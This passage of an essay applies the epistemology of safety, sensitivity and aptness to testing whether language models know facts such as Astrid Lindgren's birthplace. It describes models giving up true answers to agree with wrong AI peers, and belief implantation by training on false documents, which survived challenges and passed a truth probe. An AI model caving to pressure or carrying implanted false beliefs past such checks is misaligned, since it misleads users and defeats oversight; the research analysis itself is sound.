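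The following table gives invented results for a model that has answered "Sweden" to the question about Lindgren.

| Close cases | Questions asked | Answers given | True answers | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, sampled again | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| The same question in other words | 20 | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| The same question after harmless text, such as a recipe | 20 | 18 | 17 | 94% |
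| Neighbour questions about where other Swedish authors were born | 40 | 32 | 24 | 75% |

The last column leaves out refusals, for the same reason that looking at the squirrel didn't count against the belief about the car. The number of refusals still matters to users. A model that refused 39 of the 40 neighbour questions and got the other one right would have a perfect score on them.

The separate rows are more useful than the overall figure of 90%, which depends on the mix of questions. On Pritchard's version of safety, one could require almost no errors in the first two rows, where the cases are closest, and accept more on neighbour questions.

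Neighbour questions also need to be of comparable difficulty. Asking which village each author came from would repeat the mistake about Mia, because a model may be reliable about countries but unreliable about villages. Its errors about villages would then be weak evidence of whether it could easily have got Lindgren's country wrong.

### What thirty correct answers establish

The first row looks conclusive, but it leaves room for a fair number of errors. Suppose the model has a probability *e* of giving a false answer each time, and that the samples are independent. The probability of 30 true answers in a row is

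(1 − *e*)³⁰

If the error rate *e* is 9.5%, the chance of getting 30 correct samples out of 30 is about 5%. So after 30 correct samples out of 30, we can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is no higher than about 9.5%. We would need 299 correct samples in a row to bring this limit below 1%.

Selection makes the problem slightly worse. If a researcher tests many questions and keeps those the model answers correctly in all 30 samples, some will pass by luck. A question that the model gets wrong 2% of the time has about a 55% chance of passing.

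More samples would reduce these uncertainties, but they would only measure the luck involved in sampling. They would not reveal whether a model relies on the sound of a name. Such a model could be right about Astrid Lindgren in all 300 samples and wrong about Charles Lindbergh just as often.

### Neighbour consistency

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether a model that consistently answers a question correctly can still be swayed. They took 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. They then showed the model a discussion in which other AI systems all gave the same wrong answer, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when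 its supposed peers named him.

They proposed that a model's answers to neighbour questions would be a better guide to which facts it holds firmly. Their neighbour-consistency score is

*S* = *p*(target) × [*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ]^(1/*m*)

Here *p*(target) is the share of samples in which the model answers the original question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the corresponding shares for *m* neighbour questions. The exponent stops the score from shrinking just because there are more neighbours.

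Suppose a model names Astrid Lindgren as the author of *Pippi Longstocking* every time. It answers four neighbour questions about her correctly in 100%, 90%, 90% and 40% of samples. The product of these shares is 0.324, and the score is its fourth root, about 0.75. An ordinary average would be 0.80. If the model never answered the last question correctly, the score would be zero, however well it did on the others.

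The researchers built a set of 2,000 questions with an average of 7.84 neighbours each. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the neighbours as yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Automatic checks removed many of them, and at least two of three human experts had to approve each one that remained.

Xu and colleagues justify the score by comparing two hypotheses: that the model has a connected understanding of the subject, and so should get nearly all the neighbours right, or that it has memorised only the one fact, and so should do no better than chance. Guessing would get eight yes-or-no neighbours all right about once in 256 attempts, so a perfect set of answers strongly favours the first hypothesis over the second. But there are other possible explanations, such as that the model has memorised eight separate facts about a famous person.

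The format also makes low scores harder to interpret. If a third of the questions have three options and the rest are yes-or-no, random guessing produces a score of about 0.44. An unclear question can also lower the score unfairly. When asked which queen co-founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii, one model always said Queen Emma, but it answered "No" when asked whether "Emma" was remembered as the founder of a hospital there. The researchers interpret this as a gap in what the model knew, but the second question didn't specify which Emma it meant.

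A bigger limitation is that the neighbour questions are about the answer, not the subject of the original question. This works for "Who wrote *Pippi Longstocking*?", because the neighbour questions are about Lindgren. But for "Which country was Astrid Lindgren born in?", they are about Sweden, so a model that inferred "Sweden" from the sound of her name could answer them all correctly without having stored anything about her. Testing its answer about her birthplace would require neighbour questions about Lindgren herself or about the birthplaces of comparable writers.

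### How high and low scorers differed

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used four open models with roughly 30 billion weights each, all released in 2024 or 2025 and now well behind the leading ones. For each model, they kept the questions it had answered correctly in all 30 samples and ranked them by neighbour-consistency score. They then compared the top 35% with the bottom 35%. These are the results after a single interfering message from a peer:

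| Model | Accuracy, high scorers | Drop | Accuracy, low scorers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 84.0% | 16.0% | 74.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 | 82.4% | 17.6% | 70.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 88.1% | 11.3% | 77.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 71.4% | 28.3% |

The drops are relative to accuracy without interference, which was at least 99.4% in every group, so they are almost the same as drops in percentage points. Accuracy here means the share of given answers that were true. Qwen3-Thinking, which generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, declined to answer more often on the low-scoring questions, so its users would have received fewer true answers than the table suggests.

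The neighbour score therefore predicts a difference in accuracy that 30 correct samples can't, since the questions in both groups all had 30 correct samples. The gap was similar for Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. It was less regular between the highest and lowest scores. For Qwen3-Thinking, the top and bottom 5% had accuracies of 86.9% and 83.0%, with only 27 questions in each group.

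It is less clear that connected knowledge protected the high-scoring questions. Their median popularity was about 7 on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 for the low-scoring questions, and they were also easier. Popular facts usually appear many more times in training data, which could make a model both better at the neighbours and more resistant to interference, even if the neighbours don't support the original fact. Comparing high- and low-scoring questions of equal popularity would help separate the two explanations.

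None of these drops is close to the pilot's fall to 33.8%. The paper's appendix explains part of the difference. In the pilot, every peer supported the same wrong answer, while the figures in the table come from a single interfering message. But when the researchers later showed the same Qwen3 model a unanimous group of wrong peers, it still answered 81% of the high-scoring questions and 62% of the low-scoring ones correctly. If these were again the top and bottom 35%, overall accuracy would have been about 50% even if the model had failed every question in between. So unanimity alone doesn't explain the pilot's result. The pilot may also have used more peers, or questions with more tempting wrong answers. The 33.8% is best treated as the result of one harsh test, not as typical.

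### When giving way is reasonable

False testimony in the prompt is also evidence. If several well-informed colleagues mistakenly contradict someone about who is vice-president of a mathematical union, she might sensibly change her mind. Her new belief would be false, but this wouldn't show that she lacked knowledge before they spoke.

An example with invented figures shows that just two peers who support the same alternative can outweigh a model's own answer. Suppose the model's answer is 95 times as likely to be true as that alternative, and each peer names the correct answer 80% of the time and any particular wrong answer 4% of the time. Each peer who independently supports the alternative multiplies the odds in its favour by 20. After one such peer, the odds still favour the model's answer by 95 to 20. After two, they favour the alternative by 400 to 95. The model should then switch,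 even though its original answer was true and came from a good memory.

If the model's initial odds on its answer were 9,500 to 1, it should keep that answer when three peers disagree and switch when a fourth does. So a model that updated sensibly would also switch less often when its initial odds were higher. A gap between high- and low-scoring answers would be expected from such a model too, so the gap alone isn't evidence that the low-scoring answers were fragile in any objectionable way.

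The instructions somewhat weaken this defence. The researchers asked for the model's own best answer "based on your training", which suggests that it should rely on memory rather than on its peers. But they also described the task as collaborative and the peers as other AI systems, so the model had some reason to consider the other answers.

One of their results is hard to explain as sensible updating. When five peers gave the wrong answer and a sixth gave the right one, the model did much better than when all the peers were wrong. On the figures above, a single dissenter would cancel out only one of the five, and the other four should still have been enough to change the model's answer. Xu and colleagues compare this to Asch's experiments on conformity, in which people were much less likely to go along with a group's wrong answer if even one other person rejected it. Seeing the correct answer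 in the prompt may also have made it easier for the model to retrieve.

Prompting Qwen3 to reconsider its first response also had a large effect, reducing the drop for low-scoring questions from 28.8% to 16.0%. By contrast, asking Qwen2.5 to reason before answering increased its drop from 25.7% to 31.6%. Qwen3's improvement suggests that some of its switches were not settled judgments. But a request to reconsider can also hint that the first response was wrong, which would push a model that had just abandoned a true answer back towards it.

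These experiments also change the model's method, so they test something other than the safety of its original answer. The model first answered from memory alone, but after seeing its peers' answers it had to weigh memory against testimony. If we hold the method fixed, the second case isn't close to the first, just as Oscar's dream isn't close to his seeing the desk. Someone who wants to use a model alongside other AI systems still needs to know how often it gives way to their answers, because weighing testimony is part of the method there.

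A second kind of interference in the same study tests safety better because it contains no false statements about the question. If the correct answer is Newton, for example, the peers mention true facts about Leibniz, which give the model no good reason to change its answer. In one case, a peer merely agreed that Queen Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom, and the researchers then asked which queen co-founded the hospital in Hawaii. The model had always said Queen Emma, but now it said Queen Victoria. It could therefore easily have given the wrong name, however clearly it had stored the right one.

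Xu and colleagues report that, with this kind of interference, the difference between high and low scorers widened as the number of messages grew. This supports the neighbour score better than the results with false testimony do, because it is harder to explain as sensible updating. The test is still imperfect, since a reader may assume that whatever comes before a question is relevant to it. Unrelated text, such as the recipe in the earlier table, would avoid this problem.

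They also cite other 2025 work on the effects of context, including Geng and colleagues' *Accumulating context changes the beliefs of language models*, as evidence that even subtle cues can gradually change what a model appears to believe. If so, an answer may be less safe late in a long conversation than a test in a fresh one suggests.

Training can make answers more stable. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 didn't know and trained it on reworded questions and answers about them. It was then right 92.4% of the time, but only 30.9% under interference. When they also trained it to give the same answers after various related and unrelated passages, it was right 93.0% of the time, and 60.6% under interference. Such training makes a true answer safer, but the researchers acknowledge that it could also entrench a false one. A model trained this way to say that Lindgren was born in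 Norway could keep saying so even when the surrounding text corrected it.

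## Testing whether a model's answer depends on the fact (sensitivity)

Suppose Astrid Lindgren had been born while her mother was travelling in Denmark, and then taken home to Sweden. Biographies would have given Denmark as her birthplace. A model that recalls birthplaces would probably have learned this and answered "Denmark", while a model that infers them from the sound of a name would still have answered "Sweden", because her name would have been the same.

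In 1981, the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a true belief is knowledge only if it depends on the facts in this way. He proposed two conditions, both of which hold fixed the method a person uses to decide whether a proposition is true:

- Sensitivity: if the proposition were false, and she used the same method, she would not believe it.
- Adherence: if the proposition were true, and she used the same method, she would believe it.

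According to the essay collection *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*, Nozick called the first condition "variation" and used "sensitivity" for the two conditions together, but philosophers now use "sensitivity" for the first alone.

To test whether a belief is sensitive, we consider the closest cases in which the proposition is false, however remote they are, and check whether the person still believes it. To test whether it is safe, we instead consider close cases in which the person has the belief and check whether it is true. If we consider only the statement "Sweden", even an answer based on Lindgren's name counts as safe, because she could not easily have been born anywhere else. But it isn't sensitive, because the model would have given the same answer if she had been born in Denmark.

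Adherence is needed to exclude guesses. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has restated Nozick's idea in terms of conditional probability, which suits models whose answers vary from one sample to the next. The following figures are invented:

| How the model answers | Says "Sweden" if she was born in Sweden | Says "Sweden" if she was born in Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97% | 3% |
| Sound of the name | 95% | 95% |
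| Random choice among 20 countries | 5% | 5% |

The guessing model rarely says "Sweden" in the Danish case, so it looks almost as good as recall when judged by the last column alone. It fails on adherence because it rarely says "Sweden" in the Swedish case either.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* describes a case that shows why the method matters. A man knows that his mother is not the assassin because she was with him at the time of the killing. If she had been the assassin, he would still have believed her innocent, but out of loyalty rather than from remembering that she was with him. A model may likewise recall a person's birthplace when it can and guess from the person's name when it can't. If it recalled the answer, what it would have guessed doesn't count against that answer. The test still needs a rule for what counts as the same method, which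 is the generality problem again. *When Sensitivity Conflicts With Closure* points out that Nozick acknowledged this need.

### Why questioning one model is not enough

A researcher can easily test safety by asking the same model many questions, but sensitivity is harder to test. If Lindgren had been born in Denmark, the training text would have been different, and training would have produced different weights. The researcher has only the model trained on text from a world where she was born in Sweden, and asking it questions cannot turn it into the other model.

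A researcher could ask the model to suppose that Lindgren was born in Denmark, but this tests how well the model follows a supposition. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that further training could teach a model to use a supposition in the prompt, but not to ignore one that was irrelevant to the question. Neither result shows what the model would have learned from different texts.

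Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes the same limit from another angle. A trained model inherits the effects of corrections that people made before its training ended, as when an editor fixed a wrong birthplace in an encyclopedia. But once training is over, a new fact has no way to reach the model's output unless something else brings it in, such as a search tool. (Reynolds also writes of "truth-tracking", but he means patterned support for getting things right, not Nozick's conditions.)

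A model's answer depends on the fact only if the fact affects the training texts, the texts affect the weights, and the weights affect the answer. Researchers can't change where Lindgren was born, so they change the texts or the weights instead.

| What researchers change | What they leave alone | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the training text, with a new model for each version | The rest of the text | The answer depends on what the texts say |
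| The date on which the training text ends | The training method, as far as possible | Newer texts can replace an older answer |
| A page that a search tool retrieves | The weights | The answer depends on the page |
| The weights | The texts | The model uses whatever the edit changed |

None of these experiments tests whether biographers would have noticed a Danish birth. We have to judge that from what we know about how people write biographies.

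### Changing the training text

Training new models on altered text comes closest to what Nozick's condition requires. The researcher replaces the fact but keeps the document, unlike in counterfactual memorisation, where the researcher removes the document.

The researcher should also change only the sentences about Lindgren's birth and whatever follows from them. If she had been born on a trip to Denmark, she would still have been a Swedish author who wrote in Swedish. Replacing every "Sweden" in her biographies with "Denmark" would make her a Danish author, and a model might then answer "Denmark" because of her nationality without having learned where she was born.

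In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied what models learn when their training text contradicts itself. He wrote 5,000 mathematical problems and included each one twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one condition the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced the errors for every problem of a given type. He then trained small models from scratch and measured how much probability they gave the correct solution:

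share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + the sum of *P*(false) over all possible errors]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. A model with 86 million weights scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the consistent false rule (49.3% on problems where the solutions were equally long). Models with up to 3.08 billion weights scored between 54.5% and 56.8% with random errors and between 49.3% and 50.7% with the false rule.

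The result depends heavily on whether the correct solution is compared with one error or with all possible errors combined. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among 12 possible errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution beats any single error, even though it is no more probable than the errors combined. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the error in the text, the 86-million-weight model gave the correct one a higher probability in 87.4% of pairs.

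These experiments couldn't change a fact, since the answer to a sum can't be different. Krestnikov also ran a version with facts that could have been otherwise. He took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made altered copies in which, for example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of both, models preferred the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of new pairs. He had no good control for length here, so the exact figures matter less than the lack of any clear preference for the true version.

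These results are mildly encouraging for the Lindgren case. They give no reason to think that a model would have failed to learn "Denmark" if all her biographies had consistently said so. But a model learns a consistent falsehood just as readily. One of Krestnikov's false rules, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, was a partial exception. The correct solution was somewhat favored there (55.6%), and he can't yet explain why. He also makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

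*DATE-LM* (2025) includes a similar experiment on an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B. After further training on a mixture of correct and altered facts, the model gave the altered answers much more often. Its accuracy on the correct facts didn't improve, probably because it had already learned them.

### Invented people

Facts about real people are awkward to alter because, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes, it is hard to estimate how often a particular fact appears, even with full access to the training data. The paper therefore uses invented facts, such as the claim that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training text states each fact in several wordings but doesn't include the test questions.

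Invented biographies serve the same purpose. Those in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) give each person a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and location, chosen so that none can be worked out from the others. Apart from lucky guesses, a correct answer about the birthplace must then come from the text that states it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) gives 1,000 invented people two conflicting biographies each and another 1,000 a single consistent one, and compares a model trained on this mixture with one trained on text without the conflicts.

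A researcher could adapt this method to separate recall from the name heuristic. She would invent authors with Swedish-sounding names, assign Danish birthplaces to a random half, and train a model on the resulting biographies. She would then swap the birthplaces and train a second model. Answers should change with the swap only if the models recall them rather than infer them from names. The test would provide no evidence about Lindgren herself, but it would measure how often this training method produces answers that depend on the birthplaces in the biographies.

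She would also need to train several models on each version, because answers can change during training for reasons unrelated to the altered fact. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive stages of OLMo 3, a family of models with public training data. One test gave the model a few sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer broke the pattern. The model with 32 billion weights scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. If she trained only one model on each version, she could mistake such a swing for the effect of the altered fact.

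### When the texts repeat a mistake

A model whose answers follow its training text will also repeat that text's errors. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common myths and misconceptions. In an example from *DISCO* (2025), models asked which company makes the objectively best razor often answer "Gillette", probably because their training text contains the company's advertising. The preferred answer is that there is no objectively best razor.

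Krestnikov's experiments show how strongly frequency matters when a mistake is consistent. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

More training doesn't reliably fix this. Wen and colleagues showed OLMo 3 some obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then tested it on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. As training went on, the models repeatedly switched between picking what is true and picking what sounds true, rather than improving steadily. The models hadn't had the later training that commercial products receive, so the result concerns the effect of learning from text alone.

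Sensitivity is a condition on true answers, so a misconception doesn't violate it directly. But true answers can come from the same kind of source as misconceptions. Suppose a razor company's advertisements claim that it sells more razors than anyone else, and it does. If the company would have made this claim even if it were false, and the model learned it only from the advertisements, the model would have given the same answer if a rival had sold more. Its answer is true but not sensitive, even though it recalled a stored claim and didn't guess. Reynolds makes a related point about propaganda, which may leave patterns in a model as lasting as those left by a scientific literature, although propaganda is shaped by its effect on an audience.

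So to assess sensitivity, one has to establish both whether the answer depends on the texts and whether the texts depended on the fact. What texts say about an author's birthplace usually does depend on the fact, because biographers check birthplaces and have little reason to prefer one country to another.

### Facts that changed

Researchers can sometimes test sensitivity without falsifying documents, because the fact itself has changed. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. A model whose training text ends in 2024 should name Francis as pope, and one whose text ends in 2026 should name Leo. If both do, the answer has changed with the fact.

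But Nozick's condition requires a slightly different comparison. The later text still contains twelve years of articles about Pope Francis. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) predicts that facts like this will cause conflict within a model's memory, because its training text supports more than one answer. If Lindgren had been born in Denmark, no earlier articles would have placed her birth in Sweden. A model that failed to replace Francis with Leo might therefore still have learned a Danish birthplace correctly. Two models released a year or more apart also tend to differ in size and training method, so a changed answer may have more than one cause.

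Events after training show the limit that Reynolds describes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked an unaltered Llama 3.3 70B about events that happened after its training text ended. The model declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it often favoured a false version in which the event hadn't happened. They attributed this to choosing surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, which made the false versions seem more plausible. If one of these events hadn't happened, the model would have given the same answer, and it would have been true.

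### Changing a retrieved page

When a model answers with the help of a search tool, a researcher can directly test whether the answer depends on the retrieved page. She changes "Sweden" to "Denmark" in that page and asks the question again. The test doesn't change the model's weights, so it takes little compute and can be run on the product people use.

This test works best for facts the model can't already have stored. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested which sources 13 models preferred, using 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, buildings and events, so the models couldn't rely on memory to choose between the claims.

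When the altered page is about a real author, the model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the page. To measure this, we first need to know what the model has stored. *Task Matters* (2025) counts an answer as stored only if the model gives it under every wording of the question and rejects the alternatives.

*Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models relied more on memory when the conflicting text in the prompt was longer. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gave nine models data to write about and had two other models, DeepSeek and Kimi, score the results. With DeepSeek as judge, seven of the nine were more faithful to data they took to be factual than to data they took to be false, while the other two, both small, did the opposite. With Kimi as judge, the differences were much smaller, and two models showed no clear difference.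 So stored information can interfere with how models use the information in a prompt, but the size of the effect seems to depend on which model is the judge.

A model that keeps answering "Sweden" when one page is altered to say "Denmark" may still be sensitive to the fact. If Lindgren had really been born in Denmark, both the page and the model's weights would have reflected that. Changing only the page shows which source has more influence when the two disagree. (Whether a model should follow misleading text is a separate question, discussed under safety.) To test the whole product, the researcher would have to change the page and the training text together.

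If the answer does change to "Denmark", it depends on the page, but the page may be a spoof or years out of date. Reynolds calls retrieval "decorative" when it runs without supplying the relevant fact, for example because the index is old or the tool returns half a record.

### Editing the weights

Researchers can also edit a model's weights to change a stored fact. If they change Lindgren's stored birthplace to Denmark and the model then answers "Denmark", the edited state evidently affects the answer.

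Passing an editing test doesn't show that the model's original state tracked the world. Moving the hands of a stopped clock changes what people say when asked the time. This shows that they read the hands, but not that the hands would have moved if the time had been different. Similarly, a model that had stored a popular mistake could pass an editing test as easily as one that had stored a fact. Sensitivity concerns how the original state came about, and the edit bypasses that process.

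Editing can still show how well a fact is connected to everything else a model does. Slocum and colleagues gave 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, in three ways. The first was an instruction in the prompt, the most effective of 20 versions. The second was AlphaEdit, a method for making precise changes to the weights. The third was further training on 40,000 invented documents supporting the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Others ranged from a plausible falsehood about recent news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

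They then tested whether the claims affected related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model by telling it that its recent training had been false or by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Claims inserted with AlphaEdit rarely carried over to related tasks. Claims in the prompt carried over, but when challenged, the model often dropped them and went back to what it had stored. Claims from documents usually carried over and survived the challenges, except for some of the most absurd ones.

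The researchers also compared the internal patterns of implanted and genuine facts. They gave a smaller Llama model 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and trained a probe to tell true from false. The probe missed all of the false claims about events after the model's training ended and three of the five about earlier news. It caught most of the less plausible false claims.

Training on documents is the closest of the three to the changed corpus. The result supports the view that a model can absorb a fact from text and use it widely, as it would have had to do with a Danish birthplace. But the training worked even though every claim in the documents was false. So a tester who found a well-connected belief about Lindgren, with the internal marks of a genuine fact, still couldn't infer that it came from texts that followed the truth.

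### The closure objection

Many philosophers reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge because it conflicts with closure under known entailment. This is the seemingly obvious principle that if someone knows one thing and correctly deduces another from it, she knows the second thing too.

Take a model that recalls Lindgren's birthplace, and compare two statements:

1. Lindgren was born in Sweden.
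2. It is not the case that Lindgren was born in Denmark and her family deceived every biographer about it.

The first statement entails the second. The model's answer to the first is sensitive, because in the closest case where that statement is false, biographers say so. Its answer to the second is not sensitive, because if that statement were false, every biography would still say Sweden and the model would still deduce that there had been no deception. So if sensitivity is necessary for knowledge, someone who relied on the same biographies could know the first statement and deduce the second from it without knowing the second.

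Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, reports an even stranger consequence, which Nozick himself pointed out. A person can know a conjunction without knowing one of its parts. In the closest case where statements 1 and 2 are not both true, the birth is an ordinary Danish one and the biographies report it. Belief in the conjunction is therefore sensitive, although belief in statement 2 alone is not.

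Nozick welcomed the failure of closure because it gave him a reply to the sceptic. The sceptic argues that someone sitting in a chair in Jerusalem doesn't know she is there, because she can't rule out being a brain in a tank on Alpha Centauri with artificial experiences. Nozick accepted that she can't rule out the tank but held that she still knows she is in the chair. Fred Dretske, who had defended a similar view, accepted that it sounds absurd to say "I know it's a zebra, but I don't know that it isn't a cleverly disguised mule". He thought such sentences were true but misleading in conversation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Hawthorne replied that this might explain why people avoid saying them, but not why people believe the closure principle.

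Another response, in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, is to apply the condition to a person's reasons. On this view, a true belief is knowledge if it rests on reasons that wouldn't have existed if the belief were false. Its defenders say this preserves closure, but whether it does so here depends on what counts as the model's reason for statement 2. If the reason is the fact that Lindgren was born in Sweden, it couldn't have existed if she had been born in Denmark, but it could have if the reason is only that the biographies give Sweden as her birthplace.

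A tester doesn't have to settle this, since she can use sensitivity as evidence about an answer without requiring it for all knowledge. She must still test each statement separately, because a good result for "Lindgren was born in Sweden" doesn't carry over to everything that follows from it.

### Induction and necessary truths

Requiring sensitivity also seems to rule out ordinary knowledge of things nobody has checked. In an example of Sosa's, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. She surely knows this. But if the bag had got caught on the way down, she would still have believed that it would soon be in the basement.

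Requiring sensitive reasons doesn't help here. In a case the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses against Dretske, someone believes at noon that Jones is the head of her department, because she remembers his appointment and the website lists him. Five minutes later, lightning kills him. If it had struck ten minutes earlier, she would have had the same reasons at noon, but her belief would have been false. Most people would still say she knew at noon who the head was.

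One reply is to replace sensitivity with safety, as Sosa did. If the chute is in good order, the bag could not easily have caught, so the belief about the basement is safe. This seems right, and it suggests judging a model's statements about the present by their safety too. A model that names Jones from memory would have named him even if he had left the post after training ended. All such statements fail the sensitivity test, but the chance of error is small for a post that people hold for life and much larger for one that changes every year, and users need to know the difference.

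Necessary truths cause the same trouble for sensitivity as for safety. A model that picked 156 at random as the answer to 12 × 13 passes automatically on the usual reading of such conditionals, because the answer could not be anything else. Nozick relied on adherence for these truths, and adherence does exclude the random pick. A tester can learn more by changing the numbers in the question, as in the earlier tests of arithmetic.

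Sensitivity now has few defenders as a general account of knowledge. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* offers thirteen new counterexamples to Nozick's theory. Only four of the thirteen essays in the collection *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* defend the principle, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Most of the criticism concerns whether knowledge always requires sensitivity. It leaves open whether sensitivity can distinguish a birthplace that a model recalled from one it inferred from a name.

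### Which statements the test can inform

The test is most useful for contingent facts about particular people and things, when ordinary records would have differed if the fact had. Examples include birthplaces, publication dates and who held an office at a given time. Even for these facts, a retraining experiment gives a result about a training method and a type of fact. Applying that result to one answer from a commercial model requires separate evidence that the model recalled that answer.

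Sensitivity is easier to test when a model takes a statement from a retrieved page, since the researcher can alter the page and question the same model again. Statements about current affairs made from memory alone need no experiment, because the model would give the same answer whether or not the fact had changed since training ended.

An answer can also be sensitive to the fact when the model deserves no credit for it. In the earlier example, a product checks a model's guesses against a hidden database. If the person had been born in Denmark, the database would have listed Denmark, and the user would have read "Denmark". The product's answer depends on the fact, but the model's weights contribute nothing to that dependence. To find this out, the researcher would have to switch off the database and repeat the test.

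## Knowing when to answer and when to abstain

In an earlier example, a model had stored the birthplaces of 34 out of 321 obscure people and guessed the rest. The 34 recalled answers may all be apt, but a user can't tell them from the 287 guesses. The model would be far more useful if it answered those 34 questions and said "I don't know" to the others. To do that, it would need second-order competence, the ability to judge whether one's own attempt would succeed aptly. Sosa explains this ability by turning from target archery to hunting.

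### Diana's choice of shots

Unlike an archer in a competition, who has to shoot when her turn comes, Diana, the huntress in Sosa's example, chooses her shots. Suppose she shoots at distant prey in poor light and a strong wind, when better targets are likely to appear soon. In *The Virtue Epistemologists*, an interview with Marshall (2016), Sosa says that her skill with the bow may still enable her to hit the prey. If it does, the shot is apt even though she chose it badly.

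How much risk Diana should accept depends on the hunt. A long shot makes more sense when her quiver is full than when she has one arrow left. Reasons from outside the hunt, such as a hungry family at home, don't make a shot a better choice, though they may matter a great deal in other ways.

Sosa also assesses the shots that Diana doesn't take. Diana does well not to shoot when her chance of success is too low. Her full aim is therefore to shoot if and only if the shot would be apt, and she can fail by shooting too readily or by passing up shots she would have made. An archer who shot only at targets a foot away would hardly ever miss, but her competence would be unimpressive.

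In this theory, suspending judgement on a question means declining to affirm an answer, and it is the right choice when the affirmation wouldn't be apt. Sosa finds the same idea in Descartes, who thought that someone who affirms what he doesn't clearly grasp is at fault even if he happens to be right. Sosa contrasts this with William James's aim of gaining truth and avoiding falsehood, by which a lucky true answer is a gain.

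Some refusals to answer are not suspensions of this kind. Schechter mentions someone who has good evidence about how a film ends but puts off judging to avoid spoiling the surprise. Similarly, a model that withholds a private person's address may have the address stored. A tester should count such refusals separately, because they are not evidence that the model would have answered incorrectly.

### Reflective knowledge and full aptness

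In 2007, Sosa defined reflective knowledge as apt belief that the believer also aptly believes to be apt, which is roughly knowing that one knows. He later described a higher grade, full aptness. A performance is fully apt if it is apt because the performer was guided by an apt judgement that it would likely enough be apt. Someone whose belief meets this standard knows "full well".

In *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, Carter uses a basketball player to show why a judgement should guide the performance it concerns. The player correctly and competently judges that he would make a certain shot, but then flips a coin to decide whether to take it. If he shoots and scores, both the judgement and the shot are apt, but the shot isn't fully apt because the judgement had no effect on it. A model that prints an accurate confidence figure beside every answer, but answers however low the figure is, is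 in much the same position. The figure may help users decide what to believe, but it doesn't guide the model's choice to answer.

### Can the judgement come first?

The main objection is that reflective knowledge, if it is knowledge that one already knows something, comes too late to guide the belief it is about. Carter imagines a player who scores from the edge of his reliable range without realising how close to the edge he is. After the game, the player studies the tape and learns that the shot was apt, but this doesn't make it a better shot.

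Carter objects that Sosa gave reflective knowledge two jobs. One was to help people defend what they already know against a sceptic, and the other was to improve performances, which requires a judgement made beforehand. Carter therefore distinguishes descriptive reflective knowledge, which is about a belief one already has, from predictive reflective knowledge, which is about whether one would believe aptly if one came to believe. Only predictive knowledge can guide a performance, and it can be a tacit presupposition, so a player needn't stop to think before shooting.

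This answers the charge of incoherence, but memory raises a further difficulty. Diana can see how far away her prey is before she shoots, but it is less clear how someone could tell whether she would correctly recall Lindgren's birthplace before she has recalled it. People do sometimes sense that a name is on the tip of their tongue. A quiz contestant can also think "Sweden" and check whether she is sure before she says it. A model can likewise produce a candidate answer internally, or in intermediate text, before it gives its final one. The objection therefore has less force against apt statements than against apt beliefs, because a speaker can check an answer after recalling it and before stating it. The guiding judgement has to be apt but doesn't have to be fully apt, so there is no regress.

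Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection is worth much. Carter reports that Kornblith cites evidence that the colours of campaign materials influence how far people trust politicians, and that people who reflect on such beliefs tend to rationalise them instead of finding the cause. Carter replies that the evidence is mixed, since reflection does help with some logical and moral reasoning. More importantly, reflective knowledge requires an apt judgement about one's belief, not just reflection on it. This reply defends the definition but doesn't show how often anyone meets it. The same question arises for models, which can give mistaken accounts of how they succeeded.

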